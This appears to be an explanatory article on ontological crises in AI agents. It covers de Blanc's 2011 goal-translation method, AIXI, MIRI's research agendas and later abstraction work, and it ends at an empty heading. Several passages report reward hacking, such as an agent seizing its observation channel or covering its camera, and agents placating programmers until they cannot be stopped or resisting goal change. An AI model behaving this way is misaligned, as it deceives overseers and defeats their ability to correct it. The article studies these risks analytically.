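# Ontological crises, ontology identification and the later theory of abstraction in AI alignment

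## Goals, world-models and the agents MIRI studied

An agent faces an ontological crisis when it comes to believe a new picture of the world in which its goal, which made sense in the old picture, has no defined meaning. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) described the problem under that name for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Researchers there worked on it alongside their better-known work on decision theory. They also posed the companion problem of ontology identification, which is how to find, within a given model of the world, the things that a goal refers to. Since 2019, researchers have approached similar questions through a theory of abstraction.

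### A goal that loses its terms

The *world-model* of a robot vacuum cleaner is whatever it uses to predict its observations and the results of its actions. The model's *ontology* is the set of states, objects and categories used to describe the world. For a robot in a three-room flat, this could be three rooms, each clean or dirty, which makes eight possible states. A *utility function* gives each state a number for how much the agent wants it. The manufacturer might give two points for a clean kitchen and one for each other clean room.

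The robot rarely knows for certain what an action will do, so it compares actions by *expected utility*, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,U(s)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ runs over the possible resulting states, $P(s\mid a)$ is the probability of a state given the action, and $U(s)$ is its utility. If all three rooms are dirty and the battery will last for only one, trying to clean the kitchen, with an 80% chance of success, is worth 1.6 points. Trying to clean the bedroom, with a 95% chance of success, is worth 0.95, so the robot heads for the kitchen.

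A software update then replaces the map with a world-model that stores the flat as several million surface points, each with a dust density. The new model predicts much better where dirt will settle, but it doesn't represent rooms or whether they are clean or dirty. The old utility function takes a list of three rooms as its input, so it returns no number for a cloud of points. A programmer could patch the function by marking some points as "kitchen" and choosing a dust threshold. Redefining a goal's terms so that they still pick out the intended things is called *utility rebinding*. But the flat is open-plan, so two patches can treat the floor under the stove the same way and the strip in front of the sofa differently, and nothing in the new model shows which patch matches what the manufacturer meant.

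De Blanc gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers stated this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. The programmers could avoid the crisis by never letting the agent change its ontology, but de Blanc points out that such an agent would not be very powerful. They can assign utilities by hand only to states they understand, and they may not understand an ontology that the agent has built from experience.

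### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

A general theory of such agents needs a general account of learning. MIRI's researchers started from two idealizations that nobody can run.

Ray Solomonoff proposed the first of them in 1964. A predictor sees a sequence of bits, one at a time, and has to predict the next one. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs there are. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. Programs whose output contradicts the bits seen so far drop out, and the rest vote on the next bit in proportion to their weights. Marcus Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes the prior probability of a sequence beginning with $x$ as

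$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is now a universal computer, one that can run any program, and the sum covers every program $p$ whose output starts with $x$. This is the probability that the machine prints $x$ when someone feeds it coin flips in place of a program. After the bits 01010101, the program "print 01 forever" survives, and so does "print 01 four times, then zeros forever". If the second is twenty bits longer, it counts for about a millionth as much.

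The predictor's error at each step is one minus the probability it gave to the bit that came next. Hutter shows that the squares of these errors, summed over the whole infinite sequence, come to at most $\tfrac{1}{2}K\ln 2$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the true sequence. For a 1,000-bit program the total is less than 347, so the errors must approach zero. However, no computer can evaluate the scheme's sum over all programs exactly.

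Hutter's AIXI extends the idea from predicting to acting. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) traces it to two roots, Solomonoff's induction and the theory of optimal sequential decisions that von Neumann and Bellman began. In each cycle $k$ the agent sends out an action $a_k$ and receives a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_k$. Its hypotheses are programs $q$ that take in actions and put out percepts, again with shorter programs weighted more. AIXI then chooses

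$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is the total weight of the programs that would turn this sequence of actions into this sequence of percepts. That weight multiplies the reward the agent would collect up to the final cycle $m$. Working backwards from $m$ to the present, the agent weighs every percept it might receive and picks the best action at each stage. Hutter expects AIXI to be universally optimal and supports this with arguments and partial results, but he does not prove it.

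Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI are both *Cartesian*, meaning that they are outside the world and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Hutter describes the agent and environment as two machines that share an input tape and an output tape. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot access, so nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's program or drain its battery. Hutter's paper does call the agent "embedded" in its environment, but he means only that the two interact. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating him.

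The boundary also appears in the mathematics. A computer can at least approximate from below every environment that AIXI considers, but it cannot approximate AIXI itself this way, so none of AIXI's hypotheses contains an AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment may include a second AIXI, the true environment may not be among the first one's hypotheses.

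The obvious repair is to let one universal distribution cover both actions and percepts, so that the agent also predicts its own behavior. Wyeth and Hutter tried this, with mixed results. If an adversary chooses the actions, the modified distribution can fail to learn an environment that just repeats the agent's last action. They also proved that a normalized version does learn deterministic environments, and they leave open whether the agent would ever choose the troublesome actions itself. They prefer a version that MIRI researchers built with a "reflective oracle", an idealized device that answers questions about machines that use the device themselves. That agent has the same level of computability as its environments, but it still needs unlimited computing power. An *embedded agent* in MIRI's later sense is a physical part of the world and smaller than it, so its computing power is limited.

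### Goals about percepts

AIXI never has an ontological crisis, because its utility is a sum of rewards that it receives as percepts. De Blanc observes that the set of possible percept sequences stays the same however often an agent replaces the rest of its ontology. The vacuum cleaner could have had a goal of this sort, such as "the camera shows a clean floor", which means the same thing under the room map and under the cloud of points.

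A goal defined over camera images can be satisfied by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. De Blanc rejects percept-based goals because an agent's builders care about changes in its environment, and a reward signal is a proxy for those changes that the agent may learn to manipulate. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, expect agents that score very well on reward to be the type that seizes control of the observation channel. They think punishing such attempts would not help, because a capable agent would then have reason to placate its programmers until they could no longer stop it.

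How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A vacuum cleaner without an arm cannot tape anything over its lens. Hutter intended people to control the reward channel and decide what counts as good, which works as long as they keep control of it. A percept-based goal never becomes undefined, but it is about the agent's percepts when what we care about is the floor. If the goal is about the floor itself, somebody has to specify what "floor" refers to in each new model.

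### MIRI and its decision theory

The Singularity Institute spent much of its early effort on outreach. It held annual Singularity Summits from 2006 to 2012 and turned to mathematical research in 2013 (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). The immediate reason for its new name, MIRI, was that Singularity University had acquired the Summit and the two organizations wanted to avoid confusion (MIRI, 2013). The institute had also passed its rationality training to a sister organization, CFAR, which left research as its only activity. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) describes a shift away from "movement-building". Its mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence would benefit society.

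Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda divides the design of reliable agents into four topics: realistic world-models, decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, and reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. Ontology identification falls under the first. By *decision theory* they meant the problem of determining which available action is best, given a description of a world, an agent inside it and some preferences. This is more basic than the methods Hutter had borrowed from Bellman. It also concerns a different part of the expected-utility formula from the ontology problem. An ontological crisis breaks $U(s)$, because the states have changed, whereas the decision theorists worried about $P(s\mid a)$, which is supposed to describe what would happen if the agent did $a$.

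Computing the probability of an outcome given an action can fail when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. Suppose a deterministic agent in a deterministic world cares only about money and must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Its program will produce exactly one choice, say the ten. To justify this choice, the agent has to compare it with taking the five, which its source code rules out. If the agent has worked out its own behavior, it gives taking the five probability zero, so computing $P(s\mid\text{take the five})$ means dividing by zero. The agent needs a *counterfactual*, an account of what would have happened had it done something it does not do.

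Agents that reason by proof can go wrong more strangely, as *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of MIRI's research problems, explains. Suppose an agent can take either five dollars or ten, and it searches for a proof of this sentence: "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing." If it finds a proof, it takes the five, so the first half of the sentence is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic a conditional with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true, and the agent can prove this. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove that a proof of some sentence would make it true, the system can prove the sentence. So the proof exists, and an agent with enough time to search finds it and takes the five dollars. The survey presents the example, which nobody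 at MIRI expected to happen with real machines, as evidence that the consequences of an action are poorly understood even where everything about the world is known.

Decision theory became the best-known part of MIRI's program, probably because it was the easiest part to show. Its puzzles could be stated in a few lines, and philosophers had already written about them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When a deterministic agent plays against a perfect copy of itself, standard causal reasoning still leads it to defect, because that reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while varying the agent's own, even though the two moves must match. MIRI also had early results. Soares and Fallenstein cite Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that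 would have seemed best before it made its observations. They also cite programs by Bárász and colleagues that read each other's source code and cooperate in a single round without becoming exploitable. On ontology, the same agenda contained open questions and de Blanc's method, which he himself called ad hoc.

### Abstraction

Abstraction means discarding information about a system while keeping enough to answer some class of questions about it. A liter of air at room temperature holds roughly $2.5\times10^{22}$ molecules, and a full description would list the position and velocity of each. Someone who only wants to know the pressure can discard nearly all of this and keep just the temperature, the number of particles and the volume. Those three numbers aren't enough to work out where a particular molecule went.

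John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, uses the gas as his first example in *What is Abstraction?*. He calls the questions "queries" and builds the abstract model by keeping exactly the information in the concrete model that bears on their probabilities. He also points out the weakness of this definition, which is that any map counts as an abstraction if one can choose the queries afterwards to fit what the map shows. He hoped to find *natural* abstractions, where a large set of queries all need roughly the same information, as queries about a gas's later large-scale measurements do. One commenter objected that usefulness depends on goals, since an agent that cared whether a scrambled numerical code computed from a strand of DNA was prime would need a concept that is worthless to everyone else. A respondent conceded this but held that some compressed information still serves a far wider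 range of goals than other information does.

The vacuum cleaner's goal depends on that exchange, because "kitchen" and "clean" summarised detail that the old map left out. If these summaries reflect the structure of the flat, a new model that predicts the flat well should still contain what the robot needs to compute them, and the goal may survive. If they reflect only the manufacturer's habits, improving the model's predictions will not recover them.

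Wentworth used MIRI's vocabulary from the start. He described his subject as multi-level models, which represent a table, its parts and their atoms together. *Embedded Agency* lists multi-level models beside ontological crises, under world-models and separately from decision theory. But Wentworth wanted to do more than translate goals between models. AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, presents his plan as one for understanding agency itself through natural abstractions, whereas MIRI had hoped to explain agency largely through decision theory. Whether research on abstraction after 2019 took up a problem MIRI had already posed or replaced the earlier program depends partly on whether the new theory can give an old goal a meaning in a new model. It also depends on what became of the problem of counterfactuals, since an agent that knows what it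 wants still has to work out what its actions would do.

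## De Blanc's 2011 method for translating a goal into a new world-model

When the vacuum cleaner's map changed, a programmer had to decide by hand which surface points counted as the kitchen. De Blanc looked for a procedure that would make such decisions automatically. A programmer would write down one simple ontology, assign utilities to its states, and specify a family of other ontologies the agent might come to believe. The procedure would translate the utility function into every ontology in the family before anyone switched the agent on. In his paper, he simplified this to two ontologies: an old one, $O_0$, in which the programmer stated the goal, and a new one, $O_1$, which the agent now considers more accurate.

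### Finite state models

The method applies only to *finite state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent cannot observe directly. At each time step the agent sends out a *motor symbol*, such as "move left". The model then enters a state, with probabilities that depend on the motor symbol and the previous state, and gives the agent a *sensor symbol*, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. De Blanc assumes that the agent keeps the same motors and sensors when its model changes.

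Two kinds of matrix describe a model completely. Each action $x$ has a transition matrix $T^x$, whose $j$th column lists the probabilities of each possible next state if the agent takes action $x$ in state $j$. The model also has a single sensor matrix $A$, whose $j$th column lists the probabilities of each possible sensor reading in state $j$.

De Blanc's example is a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. For moving right and for sensing, the old model comes to this:

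| Present square | Square after moving right | Sensor reading in the present square |
|---|---|---|
| First | Second | Left end |
| Second | Third | Neither end |
| Third | Fourth | Neither end |
| Fourth | Fourth | Right end |

In matrix form, each row of the table becomes one column of $T_0^R$ and one column of $A_0$, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The second column of $T_0^R$ has its 1 in the third row because moving right from the second square takes the agent to the third. The second and third columns of $A_0$ are identical, so the agent cannot tell the two middle squares apart by looking. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares, but its utility function has no entry for a fifth.

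### Mapping new states to old ones

The old utility function $U$ accepts only old states, so de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from $O_1$ back to $O_0$. The new utility function is $U\circ\phi$, which applies $\phi$ first and then $U$.

The map is *stochastic*: it assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability it gives to old state $i$ when the new state is $j$, the new utility is a weighted average of old ones:

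$$U'(j)=\sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U(i)$$

De Blanc places three requirements on $\phi$. First, it should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference. Second, if the models are isomorphic (identical except for the names of their states), $\phi$ should match each state with its counterpart. Third, if they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should come close to such a matching. The second requirement is a special case of the third, though he concedes that it may look irrelevant because an agent has no need to replace a model with an identical one. He justifies the third by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the other.

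This argument is sound when both models are good. But an agent changes its ontology because the old one was wrong somewhere, and the two models may resemble each other least where the error was.

### Scoring a map

To measure how close a map is to an isomorphism, de Blanc adds a second map from the old states to the new and borrows *bisimulation*, a test from computer science for whether two systems can simulate each other. He calls the second map $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse.

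The agent could predict the effect of moving right in the new model by applying $T_1^R$ directly. It could also translate its present state into the old model with $\phi$, apply $T_0^R$ there, and translate the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. If the maps are good, the two predictions should be close, so $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ should approximate $T_1^x$ for every action $x$. Likewise, $\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}$ should approximate $T_0^x$. The models should also predict similar observations, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ to $A_0$.

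De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, this is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Nothing in the corridor is random, so each true distribution gives one outcome probability 1, and the divergence is just $-\ln q$ for that outcome. An approximation that gives the right outcome a probability of one half costs 0.69, one that gives it a tenth costs 2.3, and one that rules it out costs infinity. Adding up the divergences for all columns gives the quantity to minimize:

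$$\sum_x D_{KL}(T_1^x\|\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D_{KL}(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D_{KL}(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D_{KL}(A_0\|A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The paper's printed formula has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$ in the sensor terms. These products are undefined in the corridor example, because $A_0$ outputs three sensor readings while $\phi^{-1}$ takes four states as input. The terms used here match the description in De Blanc's text.

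### From four squares to five

De Blanc searched for the best maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The search can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, and it found several of these. The best result of ten runs gives the probabilities below, where each row of the table is one column of $\phi$:

| New square | Old first | Old second | Old third | Old fourth |
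|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one, and the squares next to the ends also have definite counterparts. The new middle square is roughly an even mixture of the two old middle squares. An agent that wanted to stand at the right end still wants to stand there. De Blanc considers this the most natural answer, though he allows that someone might defend the square one step short of the wall as the new goal, since the corridor is longer than expected.

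He applied the map only to that goal. Multiplying other utility functions by the same matrix shows what happens away from the ends:

| Goal in the old corridor | Utilities of the four old squares | Utilities of the five new squares |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand on the second square | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 |
| Get as far right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3 |

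In the second row, the agent values the new middle square at about half a point. Even if it knows it is standing there, the translation treats the square as equally likely to be the old second square, which the agent wanted, or the old third, which it did not. The agent would give up being on the middle square for certain in exchange for a 60% chance of reaching the new second one.

The maps lose some information. De Blanc remarks that going from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point, and reports the products $\phi\phi^{-1}$ and $\phi^{-1}\phi$ to show it. One column of the printed $\phi\phi^{-1}$ adds up to 1.136, although it should be a probability distribution and add up to 1. Multiplying the printed matrices gives 0.001 where the paper has 0.137, which corrects the sum apart from rounding. With that correction, an agent that starts in either of the old middle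 squares returns to it with a probability of about 0.85. The recovery is worse for $\phi^{-1}\phi$. An agent that starts in the new middle square returns to it with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to end up in either of the neighboring squares.

The corridor is also an easy test because the agent sees a distinct signal at the right end in both models. The percept-based goal "see the right-hand wall" would therefore have produced the same behavior without any translation. The sensor terms make this match almost unavoidable, since a map that sent the fourth new square to the old right end with certainty would predict the wrong sensor reading and score infinity. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) objects more generally that writers on the subject tend to pick cases where people can already tell how they would want the crisis to end.

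Goals about the middle squares are harder to translate, and the matrices may not contain enough information to settle them. Suppose the agent believed the corridor was four meters long, divided into one-meter squares, and wanted to stand between one and two meters from the left wall. It might then learn either that the corridor is five meters long, or that it is four meters long but each step covers only 80 centimeters. Both discoveries lead to the same five-square matrices, so de Blanc's method returns the same map for both. In the longer corridor, the agent should want only the second square. In the finely divided one, the stretch it wanted covers three quarters of the second square and half of the third. The method assigns 1 to the second square and about 0.5 to the third, which fits neither case.

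### Limits of the method

De Blanc wrote that he wanted to open the subject rather than close it. He admitted that the method is ad hoc and is intractable for large models. For example, the vacuum cleaner's room map had eight states, but a new map with only a thousand surface points, each either clean or dusty, would have $2^{1000}$ states, or about $10^{301}$, and $\phi$ would need a column for each. De Blanc left open how to find maps efficiently between larger, structured ontologies, and how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change.

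His first requirement creates a further limit, because the method ignores the names of states and so can't use them to tell apart two states that are otherwise alike. Suppose a coin lies under one of two cups, and nothing the agent can do or see depends on which. Swapping the two states leaves all the matrices unchanged, so a map that swaps them scores exactly as well as one that does not. If the agent's goal is for the coin to be under the left cup, the search may reverse the goal, depending on its random starting values.

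The paper got little attention at first. jimrandomh posted it on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI alignment, in a thread titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. The thread drew two comments. The first agreed that the problem was important but called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical questions. De Blanc's claims for his method are modest, which partly answers this objection. The corridor example also shows that trying an algorithm early is useful, because writing out the matrices reveals what information is missing.

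The second commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions are swapped, and wondered whether an agent using it would behave erratically as it changed ontologies. The paper doesn't explain the choice, but it fixes the direction by always treating the models' own matrices as the truth and the detours as approximations. It also adds up the detours both ways, so neither ontology gets special treatment. The opposite direction would be useless in the corridor, because it gives an infinite penalty to any approximation that allows an impossible outcome. Moving left can end on four squares in the new model but only three in the old one, so no detour through the old model can be exact, and every map would score infinity.

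Even a suitable measure only ranks the maps, and it does not show that a good one exists. Researchers first stated conditions that guarantee a translation in the 2020s, in their work on natural latents.

### Colthurst's staircase

Colthurst (2013) liked the question but had two objections to the answer. The smaller one was that the agent should not have to construct $\phi$. A scientist who finds evidence for a new theory usually learns at the same time how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, capped velocities at the speed of light and also gave a new rule for combining them. This works for theories that people wrote down with the older theory in mind, but it helps less with a model that an agent has learned from data, which may predict better without showing how it relates to the old terms.

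His larger objection was that $U\circ\phi$ may be well defined and still be the wrong utility function. For example, an agent might value positions 0 to 9 on a line by $U(x)=x$, then discover that there are really a hundred positions, 0 to 99, ten for each old one. The obvious map divides by ten and rounds down. Under the translated utility function, positions 10 to 19 are all worth 1 and position 20 is worth 2, so an agent at position 12 has no reason to prefer 17, even though it originally preferred higher positions. Colthurst compares these jumps to aliasing, the jagged distortion in a signal sampled too coarsely, and would prefer a smooth function such as $U'(x)=x/10$.

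His remedy starts with a prior over all utility functions, which is a measure of how plausible each one is before the agent considers the old goal. The agent then picks the function $U'$ with the highest prior among those that agree with the old goal on average, meaning that for each old position $x$, the mean of $U'$ over the new positions that map to $x$ equals $U(x)$. These averages place ten constraints on a hundred values, so the prior largely determines $U'$.

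De Blanc's own example does not quite satisfy the constraint. Under $x/10$, positions 0 to 9 average 0.45 where the old utility was 0, and positions 10 to 19 average 1.45 where it was 1. Every group of ten averages 0.45 too high. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere satisfies the constraint exactly and does not change the agent's preferences, because it lowers the expected utility of every action equally.

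Colthurst calls the source of the prior "meta-preferences" and admits that this only names the difficulty. He suggests favoring utility functions that are smooth, symmetric and simple. A smooth function gives two states similar utilities if the agent's actions easily lead from one to the other. But suppose a robot is risk-averse about some resource, so that it prefers a guaranteed amount to an even chance of twice as much, and then discovers a second resource that its programmers never considered. Neither mathematics nor the old goal determines whether it should be risk-averse about the second resource too, and Colthurst thinks its designers must decide such things in advance.

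The only reply to his post pointed out that de Blanc's $\phi$ is stochastic. If the probabilities shift gradually from one old position to the next, the average utility also rises gradually, and the staircase disappears. The corridor example partly supports this: the goal of getting as far right as possible gives utilities of roughly 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, with no flat stretch. But the increases near the walls are twice as large as those in the middle, whereas an even slope would rise by 0.75 each time. De Blanc's criterion makes the models predict each other and has no term for the shape of the utility function, so any smoothness is a by-product. So the method need not produce a staircase, but the agent still needs some preference about how to fill in the new values.

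### What a failed translation would do

In an informal typology listed on LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* page, Stuart Armstrong considered what would happen if methods like de Blanc's failed. In the mildest case, the agent can no longer make sense of the world and poses no danger. Armstrong thought this very unlikely, since the agent's observations and deductions would have led it to the new model. In the next case, the utility function is so scrambled that the agent cannot affect its value, for instance because the function now depends on the microscopic arrangement of a gas. He expected such an agent to do nothing.

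He considered a scrambled goal that the agent can still affect much more dangerous. The reason is what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Armstrong hoped that people might at least notice how bizarre the agent's goal had become, so he ranked a goal that resembles the original with a lot of noise added as the worst case. With only a little noise, some of the original goal's safeguards might survive.

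Commenters disputed both ends of this ranking. An agent with almost no influence over its utility might still gather resources on the small chance of finding a way to affect it. An agent with a badly scrambled goal would have good reason to keep people happy until it no longer needed them, so its goal might be no easier to detect than a slightly corrupted one.

One commenter also questioned whether the crisis would occur. If programmers specify an agent's prior probabilities and its utility function in a single ontology, the agent can never leave that ontology. It either becomes more and more confused or, if its hypotheses are rich enough, models the new physics in terms of the old ontology. The utility function still works, but it may no longer refer to what the programmers meant, a difficulty that MIRI later examined in agents with a fixed ontology of atoms. De Blanc's agent instead switches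 explicitly from one ontology to another. At the end of his paper, though, he suggested giving the agent one large model with utilities for only some of its states and letting it generalize to the rest. This would turn translation into an extrapolation problem, much like the one Colthurst wanted his prior to solve.

Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them from change. A footnote in *The Superintelligent Will* cites de Blanc for an exception: an agent might change how it represents its goal to carry the goal over into a new ontology. Such an agent would want to translate its goal faithfully, but it couldn't tell from this desire alone which translation is faithful. It would also have to translate the goal before discarding its old model, because afterwards the goal would be undefined.

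### Ontological crises in humans

De Blanc proposed studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, since an agent built to serve human values might need to do the same. Wei Dai took up the suggestion in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) but doubted that people have a method an agent could copy.

Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world-model consists of everyday objects with shapes and colors, some school-level physics, and basic psychology for people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. As with the vacuum cleaner, the utility function no longer receives the inputs it was written for, and the robot crashes.

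Dai argues that people are in a similar position, because their everyday models treat the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic kinds of thing. Pain appears in such a model as a label attached to a person. Selfishness is easy with this kind of model, since it only requires treating the object marked "self" differently from the rest. An AI whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

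Learning physics has not caused an ontological crisis for humans, and Dai thinks this is because we never replaced our everyday ontology with that of physics. We keep the everyday ontology and the goals that go with it, and use physics for certain predictions. An engineer can calculate the stresses in a bridge without deciding which movements of particles amount to a pedestrian's pain. Dai calls this clever but doubts that it would work in a future where people have many running copies of themselves or merge into group minds, because we could no longer use the everyday model to tell who counts as one person.

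One commenter said that learning apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat them. When another asked for serious practical cases, a third offered the questions of when a fetus or baby becomes able to feel pain and whether animals can. These questions are already hard because "someone in pain" has no agreed definition in biological terms.

Dai also rejected a standard example from LessWrong's description of ontological crises, in which a believer loses faith in God and must rebuild a set of preferences. Dai argued that a world of gods, people and matter hardly differs from a world of people and matter, since the second is the first with the number of gods set to zero. Both are far from a world of particles. A commenter replied that a component that turns out not to exist causes more trouble than one that turns out not to be fundamental. If pain is real and consists of particles,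 a goal about pain can be translated at least in principle, but a goal of pleasing a nonexistent god has nothing to refer to in the new model.

A commenter in the discussion also proposed a different candidate for $\phi$. A person forms a picture of the world through perception and thought, then judges that picture. The commenter argued that these steps together make a single process from the world to a judgment, so our preferences were about the real world all along. This process has the form $U\circ\phi$, with the person's own perception as the map $\phi$. Using this map requires no search, but it would also include the person's mistakes. For the vacuum cleaner, a photograph of a clean floor taped over the lens would count as a clean floor.

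Dai worried that no acceptable translation may exist. Evolution assembled our world-models piecemeal, and many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so there may be no scheme principled enough to satisfy them. Another commenter thought there were too many possible translations. If we only require that the coin-collecting robot still collect coins in the house it was built for, a great many goals over particles would satisfy that requirement, and adding more requirements may never reduce them to one.

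## Ontology identification in MIRI's research agendas, 2014–2016

De Blanc started with two world-models and looked for a map between them. Three years later, Soares and Fallenstein included ontology identification in MIRI's technical agenda. This problem starts from a goal and a single world-model. They treated it as one step toward defining what it would mean for an agent to do well in the real world.

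### Its place in the 2014 agenda

The agenda has three parts: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to keep it correctable when its designers make mistakes, and how to give it good goals. Soares and Fallenstein put ontology identification in the first part, though it could have gone in the third. It falls under *realistic world-models*, the first of that part's four topics and the study of how an agent can learn about a world and pursue goals in it while being a physical part of it.

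The next two topics are decision theory, with its problem of counterfactuals, and *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about claims that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. For example, someone could have the full plans of an elaborate machine and still not know which of two chutes a ball will leave by. The last topic is *Vingean reflection*, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, which means reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself, whose exact actions one therefore can't predict.

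Soares and Fallenstein describe how some of these topics depend on others, though they do not rank them. They expected that theories of counterfactuals and of how embedded agents learn would both need a theory of logical uncertainty. They mention no such link for ontology identification. The only other problem they tie to it is how to build multi-level world-models from sense data, which they list under giving an agent good goals. A breakthrough in logical uncertainty could therefore help with much of the agenda without advancing ontology identification.

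Soares and Fallenstein justified starting with definitions by comparing AI to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the full tree, but Shannon's description shows what practical chess programs are approximating. They wanted a similar description for agents in the real world, and the obvious first step was to find a way of scoring those agents.

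### From predicting bits to judging outcomes

To score an agent in general, one has to decide which worlds it might face, how much each world counts, and what counts as success in each. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, writes out the answers that Solomonoff's work implies. The possible worlds are the set $T$ of all programs that print bits. If $M_t$ is the bit that program $M$ prints at step $t$, and $A_t$ is the probability that agent $A$ gave to that bit being 1, the agent's score in that world is

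$$S_M(A)=\sum_t \big[M_t\log A_t+(1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\big]$$

Only one of the two terms counts at each step, because $M_t$ is either 0 or 1. As in de Blanc's corridor, the agent loses $-\ln q$ points if it gave the correct outcome a probability of $q$. The overall score weights each world by its simplicity, where $\langle M\rangle$ is the number of bits needed to specify $M$:

$$SI(A)=\sum_{M\in T}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A)$$

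Soares concedes that the score may not converge when a program prints forever. For example, an agent that always answers one half loses 0.69 points at every step. He still considers the score useful for comparing agents. The score also separates the problem from its solution, because $SI$ defines the test and Solomonoff's predictor is one way of doing well on it.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a similar test in 2007 for agents that act. The worlds are now programs that take in actions and return observations, each with a reward $r_t$, and the set $T_r$ contains only those in which the total reward always lies between 0 and 1. The score is

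$$LH(A)=\sum_{M\in T_r}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\sum_t r_t$$

AIXI shows how an agent could score well on this test, but the test scores goals about percepts, so covering the vacuum cleaner's lens with a photograph of a clean floor would score as well as cleaning the floor. Soares adds that an agent maximizing such a reward serves the real goal only where achieving it is the easiest way to produce the reward. Designers can seldom be sure that it is. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search instead produced a makeshift radio, which used the tracks on the circuit board to pick up signals from nearby computers.

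A better score would depend on what happened in the world. Soares calls the full record an *environment history*, which consists of the program $M$ together with everything the agent observed and did. With these, one could rerun the program and inspect its memory at every step. He does not write down a replacement for $LH$, but it would have roughly this form, where $h$ is the record of observations and actions:

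$$\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,U(M,h)$$

The utility function here takes a computer program and a list of inputs and outputs, but people have goals about other things, such as money, efficient flight paths or flourishing humans, in Soares's examples. Even a goal as concrete as an amount of diamond is about atoms. Computing $U$ therefore requires first finding the atoms or the money inside $M$. Soares regards this as the final step in specifying the problem that a real agent faces.

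### What the problem statement asks

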